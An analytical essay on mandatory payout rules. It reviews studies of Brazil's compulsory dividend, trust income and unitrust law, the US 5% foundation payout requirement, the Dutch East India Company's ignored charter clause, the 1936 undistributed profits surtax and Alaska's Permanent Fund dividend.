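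Martins then compared the same companies before and after the crisis. The non-payers' investment rose by about 3 points relative to the payers', but with a full set of controls the estimate fell to 0.8 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among companies with above-median debt it was still 4.7 points, though the evidence was only moderately strong (a p-value of 7.3%). When he repeated the comparison for each pair of years from 2005 to 2008, he found no effect, even for the more indebted companies. He concluded that the rule protects minority shareholders without impeding investment, except during a severe credit squeeze.

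Martins planned to treat a relative rise in the non-payers' investment as a sign of diversion, but when the rise appeared among indebted companies, he took it as a sign that they had saved cash for hard times. The second interpretation seems more natural to me for companies that could no longer borrow, and it could apply to the first result too.

The groups also differed in profitability. The non-payers' operating profits were about half the payers', though their assets were only a fifth smaller, so some of them may simply have had little to spare.

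Martins did not observe any diversion either. He inferred it from the absence of extra investment, but a company can also keep money to repay debts. His account does fit the pattern of preferred shares. In 2008, 79% of the non-payers had them, against 56% of the payers, so companies with many voteless shareholders were more likely to pay nothing. He also suspects that Brazilian controllers rarely waste money on overexpansion, because they own so much of the company that they would bear much of the loss. They are more likely to move assets or profits into other businesses they own, and a minimum dividend based on reported profit does little to stop that.

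### Why Martins and Novaes call the rule effective

Martins and Novaes judge the rule effective, though they grant that a significant fraction of companies use loopholes to avoid paying. Their main evidence is the dividend yield, which is the year's dividends divided by the share price. According to Brazil Capital Market, the published yields for 2005 to 2009 were 2.29% in Brazil and 1.38% in the United States. Counting share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders, raises the American figure only to 1.9%. In the published article, Martins and Novaes also estimated how likely each company was to pay a dividend and found that this likelihood had no effect on its capital spending.

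The yield comparison is weaker than it looks because a yield rises when the share price falls, and shares tend to be cheap where investors fear that controllers will take the profits. A company that pays 2 on a share worth 100 yields 2%, but if fear of diversion cuts the price to 60, the same dividend yields 3.3%. Taxes on dividends also differ between the two countries. A smaller proportion of companies paid any dividend in Brazil (57%) than in the United States (67%), and the proportion dropped more steeply among less profitable Brazilian companies. This is odd for a law meant to make profitable companies pay, but it is consistent with a rule that has generous exceptions.

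### Studies that find a cost to investment

Vancin and Kirch compared companies across 47 countries from 2000 to 2016, using 212,595 yearly observations, of which only 7,690 came from the five countries with compulsory dividends. They matched each company in those five countries with a similar one elsewhere by cash flow, growth opportunities, size, industry, year, national income and shareholder protection. Companies subject to the rule invested less than their matches, by 1.3% of assets. The average company in the whole sample invested 5.1% of assets, so they put the reduction at around 25%. When they matched Brazilian companies only with companies in Russia, India, China and South Africa, the gap was 2% of assets, a reduction of almost 40%.

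They also found that investment under compulsory dividends depended more on a company's own cash flow and less on its growth opportunities. One would expect this if the dividend takes cash that companies cannot easily replace by borrowing.

The size of the Brazilian estimate is hard to believe. At the usual 25%, a company would need adjusted profit equal to 8% of its assets before the compulsory dividend reached 2% of assets. It would also have to cut investment by the full amount of the dividend and be a company that would have paid nothing without the law. A larger effect is possible if retained profit also helps a company borrow, but most listed companies already pay more than the minimum. It seems more likely that the matching missed other differences between the countries. China and India grew far faster than Brazil over the period, and Greece and Venezuela, two of the five countries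 with the rule, both went through economic collapse. None of the countries adopted or dropped the rule during the study, so there was no way to compare the same companies with and without it.

Their criticism of Martins and Novaes, who did not separate companies that pay only the minimum from companies that pay more, is fair, though. The minimum can't restrict a company that would pay 40% anyway, and if most companies are like that, an average over all companies could hide harm to the rest.

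*Profit distribution and regulation* (2020) makes that separation, using 1,654 dividend distributions by Brazilian companies from 2008 to 2015. It estimates how much a company's market value rises with each extra unit of cash it holds. The rise was larger for companies that paid only the minimum, which suggests that their shareholders expected them to invest the money well and would have preferred them to keep more. In the direct test of investment, dividends reduced investment only in companies that paid more than the minimum. The minimum can't be the cause, since it does not bind those companies. The study suggests that this test is flawed, perhaps because companies with few good projects both invest less and pay more.

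*The effects of financial constraints on the market value of cash* (2024), which also covers companies on the Brazilian exchange, finds a lower value for cash. It finds no sign that investors value cash more in companies that struggle to raise outside money. Cash adds little to market value in general, especially in companies with two classes of shares, and the paper's explanation is that investors expect controlling shareholders to consume part of it. If that is right, several decades of compulsory dividends have not removed the fear that controlling shareholders will divert cash, but shareholders also lose little when a company has to pay it out.

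These studies disagree largely because they compare different things. Martins compared companies that paid with companies that didn't, all in one country. Vancin and Kirch compared countries, so their estimate includes the effects of other differences between Brazil or Greece and the rest of the world. Their findings are most similar for companies that cannot borrow. Martins found that keeping cash helped indebted companies invest in 2009, and Vancin's doctoral thesis (2018), *Investimento, distribuição de lucro e regulação*, found a larger effect on investment among financially constrained companies. The most plausible conclusion is that the rule does most companies little harm but seriously harms some when credit becomes scarce.

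*Hearing SEAE no. 02/2022 on the mandatory dividend* (2022), from Brazil's Ministry of Economy, invited public comment on the rule, especially its effects on investment and company financing. Vancin and Kirch had suggested a mandatory percentage that varies with the economy, lower in a crisis, when companies struggle to borrow, and higher in a boom, when controllers have more spare cash to misuse. That would spare constrained companies from asking for a waiver, but in a crisis it would also cut the dividends of companies that could easily pay, when their shareholders may need the money most.

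## Trusts and foundations that must distribute

Someone who leaves money in a trust can write a payout rule into the document that creates the trust. A typical will gives a trustee $1 million to manage, directs him to pay all the income to the widow for life, and leaves the capital to the children when she dies. Lawyers call the widow's right a mandatory income interest. The trustee chooses the investments but has no discretion to withhold the income from her.

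Some trusts let the trustee decide whether to pay the beneficiary all, some or none of the income. These discretionary trusts have become more common, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2018), a model law that state-appointed lawyers drafted for the states. Many trusts for surviving spouses must still pay out all their income to qualify for an estate tax deduction.

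If a trustee withholds income due to a widow, she can ask a court to order the payment. She only has to show what the trust received and what she got. She also keeps what she recovers, unlike a small shareholder, whose inquiry mostly benefits thousands of others. The beneficiary of a discretionary trust has a much harder case because she must show that the trustee abused his discretion, and a court won't step in merely because the judge would have decided differently.

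### What counts as income

Trust law traditionally treats interest, dividends and rent as income, and gains on the assets as capital. If a trust pays its income to a widow and leaves its capital to the children, the trustee can therefore change her payment by changing the investments. If he sells bonds and buys shares in growing companies that pay small dividends, her income falls and the children's inheritance grows. He may do this honestly, because the shares may be the better investment for the family as a whole.

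In 1994 the commission approved a model law telling trustees to invest prudently for total return. In 1997 it gave them a power to adjust, so that investing this way would not leave the income beneficiary with too little. The power lets a trustee count part of a capital gain as income, or part of the dividends as capital. Suppose the $1 million trust holds shares that yield 1.5%, so that an all-income clause gives the widow $15,000 a year. If the shares also rise by $45,000, the trustee could move $25,000 of capital into income and pay her $40,000.

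Under the 1997 version, a trustee could adjust only if he couldn't otherwise treat the beneficiaries impartially. The 2018 version requires only that he decide an adjustment will help him be impartial. He doesn't need court approval. He has no duty to consider adjusting or to tell beneficiaries that he could, and he isn't liable for what he does or fails to do in good faith. He must report any adjustment at least once a year.

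The act also protects some payments and people:

- Only an independent trustee can adjust. A trustee who is not independent can usually appoint an independent co-trustee to do it, however, which makes this protection weaker than it looks.
- The trustee can't change a payment that the trust document fixes as an annuity or as a set fraction of the trust's value.
- He can't reduce money that the document permanently sets aside for charity, unless both the income and the capital are for charity.
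- In trusts with certain tax benefits, including those that qualify for the marital deduction, he can't cut the income beneficiary's payment except to divide the total return reasonably.

The person who creates the trust can also rule the power out, but only by expressly denying the power to adjust.

The widow's right to "all the income" is therefore less secure than it sounds. If the trustee fails to hand over a dividend, she can sue for a definite sum. If he reclassifies the dividend as capital, she has to prove an abuse of discretion, which puts her in nearly the same position as the beneficiary of a discretionary trust. A court that finds abuse can reverse the adjustment or order a payment from the trust. The remedies listed in the 1997 act also included ordering the trustee to pay from his own money. The commission dropped this from the list in 2018, but courts can still order it.

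### A fixed percentage of the trust's value

A trustee can also pay out a percentage of the trust's value instead of its income, an arrangement called a unitrust. By the end of 2016, 36 states let trustees convert ordinary trusts to unitrusts. Michigan did not, and Greenleaf Trust's *Fiduciary's Power to Adjust* (2025) described a pending bill to add the option there.

A clause that pays 4% of value a year gives the widow $40,000 from a $1 million trust, whatever the dividends are. If the dividends are less than that, the rest comes out of the capital that the children will inherit. The table is based on a total return of 6% a year, including 1.5% in dividends, before taxes and fees.

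| | All income (1.5%) | 4% of value |
|---|---|---|
| First year's payment | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Total paid over twenty years | $471,000 | $972,000 |
| Payment in the following year | $36,000 | $59,000 |
| Capital after twenty years | $2.41 million | $1.49 million |

The all-income trust grows faster, but its yearly payment would not exceed the other trust's for about 40 years, and most widows would not live that long.

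A clause that pays the beneficiary a percentage of the trust's value stops the trustee from shrinking the payment by choosing low-dividend shares. The beneficiary and the children both gain when the assets rise, so they have less to quarrel about. The payment falls when the market does, but a trustee can soften the drop by averaging the trust's value over several years. If the trust is worth $1 million for two years and then drops to $700,000, a 4% payment on the three-year average is $36,000 instead of $28,000.

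Conversion can also reduce a payment. If the trust held bonds yielding 6%, the all-income clause would pay $60,000, and a switch to 4% would cut that by a third. Under the 2018 act, the trustee must first notify the beneficiaries. If none objects by the deadline, the trustee can convert without going to court, and can later change the percentage or convert back in the same way. If someone objects, the trustee needs court approval. A beneficiary can also propose a conversion and go to court if the trustee refuses or does nothing for 90 days.

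Many states limit the payout rate to between 3% and 5%, because a 2003 federal tax regulation accepts any rate in that range as a reasonable division of the total return. The 2018 act applies this limit only to trusts with special tax benefits. In any other trust under the act, the limit would not stop a trustee from setting the rate at 1%, so the beneficiary has to rely on her right to object.

### Moving the assets to a new trust

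A trustee who may give capital to a beneficiary can often give it instead to a new trust for her with different terms. Lawyers call this decanting. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Trust Decanting Act* (2015) is the model law. The Vermont Legislature's version, in force since July 2024, gives the general power to decant only to a trustee with discretion to distribute capital. The trustee in the widow's case, who can pay her only income, would not normally have it.

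The model law on decanting, which means moving a trust's assets into a new trust, generally forbids a trustee to use it to take away a current, unconditional right to income or to a percentage of the trust's value. States can set their own limits, and Bart (2022), in *State by State Summaries of the Uniform Trust Decanting Act*, checks for each state whether the new trust may drop such a right. The creator of a trust can also prohibit decanting in the trust document.

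Some of these protections mean little if the trustee has wide discretion over capital. *The Uniform Trust Decanting Act* (Abati and Lumpau, 2025) discusses a trust whose capital will go partly to charity after the current beneficiary dies. The model law protects the charity by restricting the terms of a new trust, but the trustee could give all the assets to the current beneficiary and leave the charity with nothing. A charity that already has an unconditional right to payments is safer, and the state attorney general can represent it when a trustee proposes to decant.

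### How the foundation requirement reached 5%

An American private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company and makes grants to other charities. Donors get a tax deduction when they give to the foundation, but working charities benefit only when it pays the money out. Congress complained about this delay in 1964 and refused to extend a more generous deduction to gifts to most foundations because they were investing the money (HistPhil, 2020). In a report on the 1969 tax act, congressional staff objected that before the money was paid out, "charity may have received absolutely no current benefit."

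The 1969 act required foundations to distribute their net income or a percentage of their assets, whichever was higher. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association that opposes higher requirements, gives the original percentage as 6% in *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015) instead list 7% for 1970 and a rate set by the Treasury after that. Congress fixed the rate at 5% in 1976 and dropped the net income test in 1981.

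The table applies each version to a foundation with $10 million of investments and $700,000 of net income, before small deductions.

| Version | Required payout | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 act | Net income or 6–7% of assets, whichever is higher | $700,000 |
| From 1976 | Net income or 5% of assets, whichever is higher | $700,000 |
| From 1982 | 5% of assets | $500,000 |

The 1976 reduction therefore did not help a foundation with high income. The 1981 change mattered more to it, because bonds then yielded over 10%, and a foundation that had to pay out all its interest could not keep up with inflation.

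According to Philanthropy Roundtable, Congress chose a 6% payout rate assuming that foundations could earn 8% a year with inflation at 2%. Real returns were negative in the 1970s, and almost 5,000 foundations, about 15% of those subject to the rule, had closed by 1974. The association blames the payout rule, which may well have contributed. But the law that created the rule also restricted foundations' dealings with their donors and their ownership of businesses, so some foundations probably closed for other reasons.

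Several European countries still use income as the base. Germany requires foundations to spend about two-thirds of their net income. Philanthropy Roundtable applied this rule to the Ford Foundation, which in 2021 had $18.1 billion in assets and received $126 million in interest and dividends. Two-thirds of that income is $84 million, which is less than 0.5% of Ford's assets and less than a tenth of the $904 million required by a 5%-of-assets rule. Ford would presumably invest differently under the German rule, but it would have little reason to seek interest and dividends.

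### What counts towards the 5%

A foundation must distribute 5% of the average market value of its investments, after subtracting debt and a cash allowance of 1.5%. It then subtracts its taxes, mainly a 1.39% tax on investment income, from that 5%. A foundation with $10 million in investments, no debt and $1 million in investment income must therefore distribute 5% of $9.85 million, less $13,900, or $478,600. Philanthropy Roundtable gets $506,400 because it adds the tax, while the statute subtracts it.

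Besides grants, a foundation can count toward the requirement its reasonable administrative costs, including salaries, trustees' fees and travel, and the cost of buildings or equipment that it uses for charity. With approval, it can also count money that it sets aside for a project and will spend within five years. If it pays more than it must in one year, it can use the excess to reduce what it owes in the next five years.

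The legal scholar Ray Madoff has objected that administrative costs in small family foundations are likely to go to the donor's relatives and friends. Philanthropy Roundtable replies that family foundations spend proportionately less on administration than other foundations, citing a study of the 10,000 largest foundations by giving and its own comparisons of 16 and 40 foundations. These samples provide little evidence about small foundations, which were Madoff's concern. Among the 15 largest foundations, expenses averaged 13.9% of spending in 2021. At that rate, a foundation that distributes exactly 5% of its assets gives about 4.3% to charities.

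Foundations can also pay into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants over time. These funds have no minimum payout. Under the statute, a foundation can normally count a grant to another ordinary foundation toward its minimum only if the recipient spends the money by the end of the following year. The statute sets no such deadline for a donor-advised fund, so a foundation can meet its minimum while the money remains in an account that it advises.

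*Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) found that foundations gave nearly $3 billion to donor-advised funds between 2010 and 2020. They gave proportionally more after high investment returns, which suggests that some were using the funds to postpone grants. Most foundations don't seem to depend on this, since Philanthropy Roundtable puts such gifts at under 3% of foundation grants in 2021.

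### Penalties, and who can complain

A foundation has until the end of the following year to make each year's distribution. After that, it owes a 30% tax on whatever it has not distributed. Congress doubled this rate from 15% in 2006. If the foundation still doesn't distribute the money after the IRS notifies it, it owes a further tax of 100% of the undistributed amount. A foundation that withheld $500,000 could owe $650,000 in tax, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Taxes for failure to distribute income* would still require it to distribute the original $500,000. The statute excuses honest mistakes in valuing assets if the foundation corrects them in time.

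This penalty is much stiffer than the 4% excise tax on a REIT that pays late. But like the REIT tax, it falls on the wrong party, since the foundation pays it with money meant for charity while the trustees who caused the shortfall pay nothing under this provision.

The people a foundation payout rule is meant to help can't enforce it. A widow can sue if her trust names her as the payee, but the foundation rule names no recipient, and the trustees can choose among almost all the charities in the country. A food bank that hoped for a grant can't show that any of the missing money belonged to it, so it has no claim to take to court. It depends on the IRS noticing the shortfall in the foundation's annual return, though the returns are public, so a journalist or a rival charity can also point it out.

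### Does the minimum become the norm?

The typical foundation pays slightly more than it must. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) gives a median payout of 5.71% of investment assets. Flannery (2023), in *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor*, calculated medians between 5.2% and 5.6% for 2015 to 2021. She works for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for a higher minimum, but her figures are close to the IRS's. Among foundations with over $1 billion, the median was 5.0% or 5.1% in most years.

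Philanthropy Roundtable prefers average payout rates, which run between 6% and 9%. These averages are a poor guide to what a typical foundation pays, because the Gates Foundation is very large and pays out about 10%. Foundations that hold almost no endowment and pass on their donors' gifts as they arrive also raise the averages. Their median payout is 60% of assets or more.

*Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* reports that John Seitz, whose firm FoundationMark tracks foundations' investments, looked at 36 of the largest foundations and found that 17 paid out less than 5% on average over five years. This may have been legal, because the deductions lower the minimum to around 4.85%, by Binfarè and Zimmerschied's estimate, and a foundation can pay a year late. If its assets grow by 10% in that year, a payment of 5% of the old value is about 4.5% of the new one.

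It is harder to say how much these foundations would pay out without a rule. University endowments, which have no minimum, spent an average of 4.3% in 2016, so the rule may raise foundations' payouts by less than a percentage point. But universities need the money for their own running costs, while a foundation could in principle keep nearly everything, as Congress feared in the 1960s. Donor-advised funds also have no minimum, and their payouts vary widely. The median exceeds 11%, yet the Council of Michigan Foundations found that 35% of the funds gave nothing in 2020.

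Foundations probably cluster at the 5% minimum payout largely because they want to last forever. Only about 2% of foundations have a planned closing date, according to an older survey that Binfarè and Zimmerschied cite. Between 1973 and 1997, 33 Michigan foundations in one study earned 5.27% a year after inflation. At a 5% payout they had a 58% chance of preserving their real value, and at 6% only 43%. For trustees who want to keep the endowment intact, the legal minimum is therefore also about the most they can pay out.

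The minimum payout also affects how foundations invest. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that when the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by one percentage point, foundations raised the proportion of their assets held in company shares by about 0.7 percentage points. The increase was larger among foundations that had been paying close to the minimum, as one would expect if the rule were causing it. Between 1991 and 2016, government bonds fell from 22% of foundations' investments to 2%. Falling interest rates would have led many investors to move out of bonds even without a payout rule, so the rule can explain only part of that decline.

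### Proposals to change the minimum

The Institute for Policy Studies wants a 10% minimum payout for foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable answers with a simulation in which a $1 million foundation earns 1.7% a year after inflation. After thirty years, the foundation's annual grants are worth about $21,000 under the 5% rule and less than $9,000 under a 10% rule.

This comparison leaves out the earlier years. For the first 13 years, a foundation that earns a steady 1.7% and pays out 10% at the start of each year makes larger grants than one that pays out 5%. Over thirty years it gives away about $1.10 million in today's money, compared with $0.95 million for the other. It ends with about $70,000, while the other has $356,000. The choice depends on whether charities need the money more now or later, and on whether the trustees can be trusted to keep spending it well.

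Congress has more often considered changing what counts toward the required payout than changing the rate. A 2003 House bill would have excluded administrative costs, and the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act of 2021 would have excluded grants to donor-advised funds and pay for family members. Neither became law. Canada raised its rate from 3.5% to 5% in 2023 for assets above about C$1 million.

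In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised the 1.39% tax on foundations' investment income in steps, up to 10% for those with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate dropped the increase before the bill became law. Because a foundation subtracts this tax from the amount it must distribute, the increase would have reduced required payouts. A foundation with $10 billion in assets and $1 billion of investment income would have owed $100 million instead of $13.9 million, and its required payout to charity would have fallen by the $86.1 million difference. The penalty for distributing too little was still 30% in a June 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

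## Two early failures: the Dutch East India Company's charter and the American tax on retained profits

The payout rules for American property trusts, Brazilian companies and private foundations have been in force for about half a century or more, and people know them because they lasted. These cases alone would probably make payout rules look sturdier than they are, so a fair test also needs rules that failed. The directors of the Dutch East India Company disregarded their payout rule from the company's first years and got away with it. In 1936 the United States began taxing companies on the profits they kept, and Congress abolished the tax three years later.

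### The charter of 1602

Dutch merchants began sending ships to Asia in 1595, through companies that each lasted one voyage. When the ships came back, the directors sold the cargo, showed the accounts, paid out the profits and asked the investors whether they wanted to join the next voyage. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) puts the average return of merchants who invested in all the Amsterdam expeditions at 27% a year.

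In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged these rivals into one company with a 21-year monopoly on the Asian trade. Investors subscribed about 6.4 million guilders. The charter gave them two protections (Reynders 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). As soon as the company had cashed 5% of a return cargo, it had to distribute the money. After ten years the directors had to open the accounts to the public, and any investor could then leave with his capital.

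Historians disagree about what the 5% refers to. In Reynders's translation it is 5% of the cargo, so almost any successful sale would have triggered a payment. Gelderblom and colleagues read it as 5% of the company's capital, or about 320,000 guilders, and note that earlier drafts had set the threshold at 10%.

On either reading, the directors owed a payment when cash came in, whether or not the company had made a profit. But they also needed that cash for the next fleet. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, a later paper by the same historians (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012), describes the capital as a revolving fund. Shareholders paid it in four instalments, and the last was only 8.3% of the total, because the founders expected returning ships to finance the fourth expedition with money they had, in effect, also promised to shareholders.

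### Eight years without a dividend

The Dutch East India Company paid its shareholders nothing until about 1610. It sent out 32 ships in its first three fleets and kept nine of them in Asia, partly to fight Spain and Portugal. The ships that returned were so worn out that refitting them cost nearly as much as buying new ones. By 1609 the war was costing over 400,000 guilders a year, and sales barely covered that.

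Gelderblom and colleagues argue that the directors broke the payout clause in these years. Even the company's harshest critic estimated its profits at 2.3 million guilders over seven years, which the historians say should have produced a dividend in most of them. On their reading of the clause the case is close, because those profits average about 329,000 guilders a year, only just above the threshold of 320,000. On Reynders's reading the directors clearly broke the clause, because the company sold cargoes and distributed none of the money.

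Shareholders could see other investors receiving large payments. Those who had financed the fleet of 1602, just before the merger, had the right to keep their stake separate, and between 1605 and 1610 they received payments worth 225% of it. That fleet had been lucky to capture a Portuguese ship worth 3.4 million guilders, but the contrast must still have annoyed the other shareholders. Bad news was also arriving from Asia. The company's shares fell from 140% of face value in 1605 to 80% in 1606.

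The critic was Isaac Le Maire, a former director who had left the board in 1605. His 85,000 guilders was the largest single investment in the company, according to *Courting conflict* (Ekama, 2018). In 1609 he petitioned Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the Republic's most senior official. He complained that the company was piling up debt and had paid no dividend, and that the directors were enriching themselves and trying to avoid the accounts due in 1612. He also warned that nobody would invest in a successor company if this one ignored its charter.

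Le Maire had a personal interest in the dispute, because he wanted the monopoly narrowed so that he could trade in Asia himself. He was also soon selling shares he didn't own, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and the state responded by banning such sales. His legal point was still sound, and Gelderblom and colleagues think many other shareholders shared his anger about the dividends.

### Payment in spices

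The directors responded with dividends. In August and September 1610 they awarded shareholders 125% of their stake in mace or money and another 7.5% in money, and in March 1612 they added 30% in nutmeg. The dividends totaled 162.5%, or about 10.4 million guilders, far more than the company could pay in cash.

The directors therefore tried to pay mostly in spices, valued at the company's own official prices. A historian interviewed by Euronews (2025) describes the mace as surplus stock that was hard to sell. A shareholder who accepted mace officially valued at 75 but could sell it for only 50 would lose a third of that dividend. Leiden Special Collections Blog's *The world's oldest share certificates* describes how Jan Brouwer, from a small town near Amsterdam, held a share of 6,000 guilders and received pepper worth 1,350. He seems to have received it in 1609, the year Euronews gives for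 the first dividend. Gelderblom and colleagues date the first award to 1610, but they found that one of the company's six local branches was already selling its shareholders spices in 1609 and setting part of the value against future dividends.

Most shareholders refused the spices. By late 1612 the company had probably settled only about a quarter of the dividend in kind. It gave those who refused 57.5% in cash that year, promised 42.5% for 1613 and left the last 62.5% until 1616, payable in cash or nutmeg. At the going interest rate of 6.25%, the full 162.5% was worth about 147% in 1612, and some shareholders waited even longer than scheduled.

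The directors were so worried about finding the money for 1616 that in 1613 they bought insurance guaranteeing that the fleet sailing that spring would bring in at least 3.2 million guilders. Shareholders took on more than 95% of this risk, so they were insuring the revenue that was supposed to pay their own dividend. Gelderblom and colleagues think the company could probably have claimed on the contract later. It didn't, perhaps because the insurers could have responded by demanding their unpaid dividends.

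### Why the state did not enforce the charter

The 162.5% equalled the shareholders' original stake plus ten years' interest at 6.25%. The directors could therefore argue that they owed nothing more, although the shareholders still had the right to withdraw their capital in 1612. The directors had already asked the States General to excuse them from publishing the accounts, because they feared that publication would start a rush to withdraw.

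The States General first demanded full accounts for the first ten years, yearly accounts after that, and seats for shareholders' representatives at board meetings. But in July 1612 it gave in and let the company skip the liquidation, and in November 1613 it also excused the company from providing the accounts. The company's capital became permanent because the state allowed the directors to break the charter.

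The shareholders could do little about it, because the charter was a contract between the directors and the States General. The shareholders had signed only the preamble to the subscription books, which committed their money for ten years. The state had its own reason to keep that money in the company, which it had pressed to attack the Spanish and Portuguese in Asia. Between 1609 and 1612 it gave the company only 390,000 guilders in tax relief, plus some ships and guns, when the fighting cost more than that every year. If investors had withdrawn their capital, the state would have had to pay for much more of the war itself or give up part of it. Officials were also often directors of the company, usually including two or three of Amsterdam's four mayors.

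A respectable argument supported the waiver. The fleet commander Cornelis Matelieff pointed out that investors who expected to leave in 1612 had no reason to pay for forts that would be useful only later, and that investors in a successor company would not join unless the forts already existed. He recommended making the company permanent. But the English East India Company, which still wound up its voyages separately, paid an average of 174% on seven voyages between 1609 and 1612, so a company could trade in Asia and still return investors' money. Van Oldenbarnevelt thought the English could do this because Dutch warships protected them, and he may have been partly right.

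Shareholders could still sell their shares, and in *The world's first stock exchange*, Petram (2011) traces the growth of the Amsterdam share market partly to the company's failure to liquidate. A sale gives one investor his money back but leaves the directors with all the company's cash, because the buyer pays the seller.

### The shareholders' second protest

The directors paid another 37.5% in 1620, shortly before the charter was due to expire. Gelderblom and colleagues read this as an attempt to keep shareholders quiet, but it failed. By then the company had borrowed millions to conquer the spice islands, and by early 1623 it owed over 8 million guilders. In 1621 and 1622 angry shareholders published pamphlets calling on the States General not to renew the charter until the directors had shown their accounts. They also demanded more power over the company.

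The States General renewed the charter in December 1622 for another 21 years and obtained a promise that a committee of shareholders could draw up accounts for publication. The directors, supported by the province of Holland, then obstructed the committee until its members gave up.

Shareholders did fairly well financially under the first charter, but they lost the power to decide when their money came back. They received 200% of their stake over 21 years, if one accepts the company's prices for spices, and still owned their shares. Lending the same sum at 6.25% would have earned them about 131% in interest, and they would still have owned the loan. Dividends later became regular. According to Euronews, the company paid every two years from 1623 and often yearly or twice a year from 1635, at first mostly in cloves and from 1646 mostly in cash.

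### The American surtax on undistributed profits

President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a tax on retained profits in March 1936. He needed revenue because the Supreme Court had just struck down a tax that paid for farm support, and Congress had voted veterans an early bonus over his veto. He also wanted to close a gap between personal and corporate tax rates. The top rate on personal income was about to reach 79%, while a company paid at most 15%, so a rich shareholder could avoid most of the personal tax by leaving profits in a company he controlled. Some of his advisers also wanted to make managers ask investors for new money, much as Easterbrook later argued.

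Roosevelt wanted the new tax to replace the existing corporate income tax, but Congress kept the old tax and added a surtax on any remaining profit that a company did not distribute. The surtax rate rose with the share of profit the company kept.

| Slice of after-tax profit that the company keeps | Surtax rate on that slice | Total surtax on a profit of 100 if it keeps everything up to the top of the slice |
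|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
| 10% to 20% | 12% | 1.90 |
| 20% to 40% | 17% | 5.30 |
| 40% to 60% | 22% | 9.70 |
| Above 60% | 27% | 20.50 |

Under the surtax, a company could keep any amount of its profit if it paid a known tax, whereas a property trust that pays out slightly too little can lose its whole tax exemption. A company that paid out $70 of every $100 in profit owed $3.60 in surtax. Companies could also count shares or notes toward the payout, provided the shareholders owed tax on them.

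The surtax was harsh on some companies. Profit used to repay debt still counted as retained, and the relief for companies whose loan contracts restricted dividends covered only contracts signed before May 1936. Some companies with large past losses owed the surtax even though state law barred them from paying a dividend.

Total dividends in the United States rose by more than half between 1935 and 1936, but profits were also recovering fast from the Depression, so the tax does not explain the whole increase. Christie and Nanda (1994), in *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax of 1936 and 1937*, found unusually large dividend increases in those years and a rise in share prices on the news of the proposal. A new tax on companies would normally lower share prices, but shareholders may have thought the extra dividends were worth more to them than the tax would cost,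 as Jensen's theory of free cash flow would predict. A rival explanation is that the proposal would also have abolished the ordinary corporate income tax, which is good news for any shareholder.

Calomiris and Hubbard (1995), in *Internal Finance and Investment*, used the surtax to identify companies that had trouble raising money. A company could avoid the 27% rate by paying out a dollar and raising a new one from investors. If it kept the dollar and paid the tax, outside money presumably cost it even more. Most companies raised their payouts enough to escape the higher rates. The minority that did not tended to be smaller and faster-growing, and their investment followed their own cash flow closely, unlike that of other companies.

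This resembles what Martins found in Brazil, where keeping cash seemed to matter for indebted companies when credit was scarce. The inference has a weakness, though, because main owners who faced a personal tax rate of 60% would want their company to keep the profit and pay 27%, even if it could borrow easily.

Business groups campaigned against the surtax from the start. They said it stopped companies from saving for bad years and favoured large companies, which already had reserves and could sell shares easily. The recession that began in 1937 made the first argument much more persuasive. The tax probably did not cause the recession, since the Federal Reserve had doubled banks' reserve requirements and the government had cut its deficit at about the same time. But whatever the cause, companies that had paid out most of their 1936 profits now had less cash to fall back on.

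In 1938 Congress cut the surtax sharply. A large company now paid 19% tax on its profits, or as little as 16.5% if it distributed all of them. Keeping a dollar of profit instead of paying it out therefore added at most 2.5 cents in tax, down from as much as 27 cents. Roosevelt refused to sign the bill but let it become law. In 1939 Congress abolished what was left of the surtax, effective in 1940.

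### One rule ignored, the other repealed

The Dutch shareholders had the better legal case, but only the States General could hold the directors to the charter, and it was using the retained money to fight a war. The shareholders got paid mainly when the directors needed something, in 1610–12 before the liquidation fell due and in 1620 before the charter came up for renewal.

The Treasury collected the American surtax with a company's other taxes, without relying on shareholders, and companies responded by paying out more. The tax failed because Congress could repeal it with an ordinary vote. Managers disliked it and had trade associations to speak for them, while the shareholders who received the extra dividends had no comparable organisation. The richest shareholders also had little reason to defend a tax designed to make them pay more tax.

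## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a state fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, children included, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, but the governor estimates that the formula in state law would have given each person about $3,650. Since 2016, the legislature has paid less than the formula provides without repealing it, whereas Congress repealed the American surtax on retained profits.

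Alaska's residents are passive beneficiaries, like the shareholders of a property trust, and the legislature and the governor are the stewards. The residents can vote the stewards out, which shareholders of the Dutch East India Company could not do. They also use the schools and roads that the withheld money pays for. Norway avoids this conflict between dividends and public services by sending its oil fund's withdrawals to the national budget and paying individuals nothing.

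### What the constitution protects

In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. According to *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruling that settled the dividend's legal status, the fund was meant to save for later generations and to keep the government from wasting the oil money expected to "flood" the state. The second aim resembles Jensen's argument about free cash flow, with legislators in place of oil executives. Governor Jay Hammond had proposed saving 10% of the state's mineral income, including production taxes. The legislature raised the rate to at least 25% but left out production taxes.

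Alaska's constitution allows the state to use the fund's principal, the money deposited in it, only for investments that produce income. It gives the earnings much less protection. They go to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law", and since 1982 the law has sent them to a separate account, now called the earnings reserve. The legislature can spend the earnings reserve by a simple majority.

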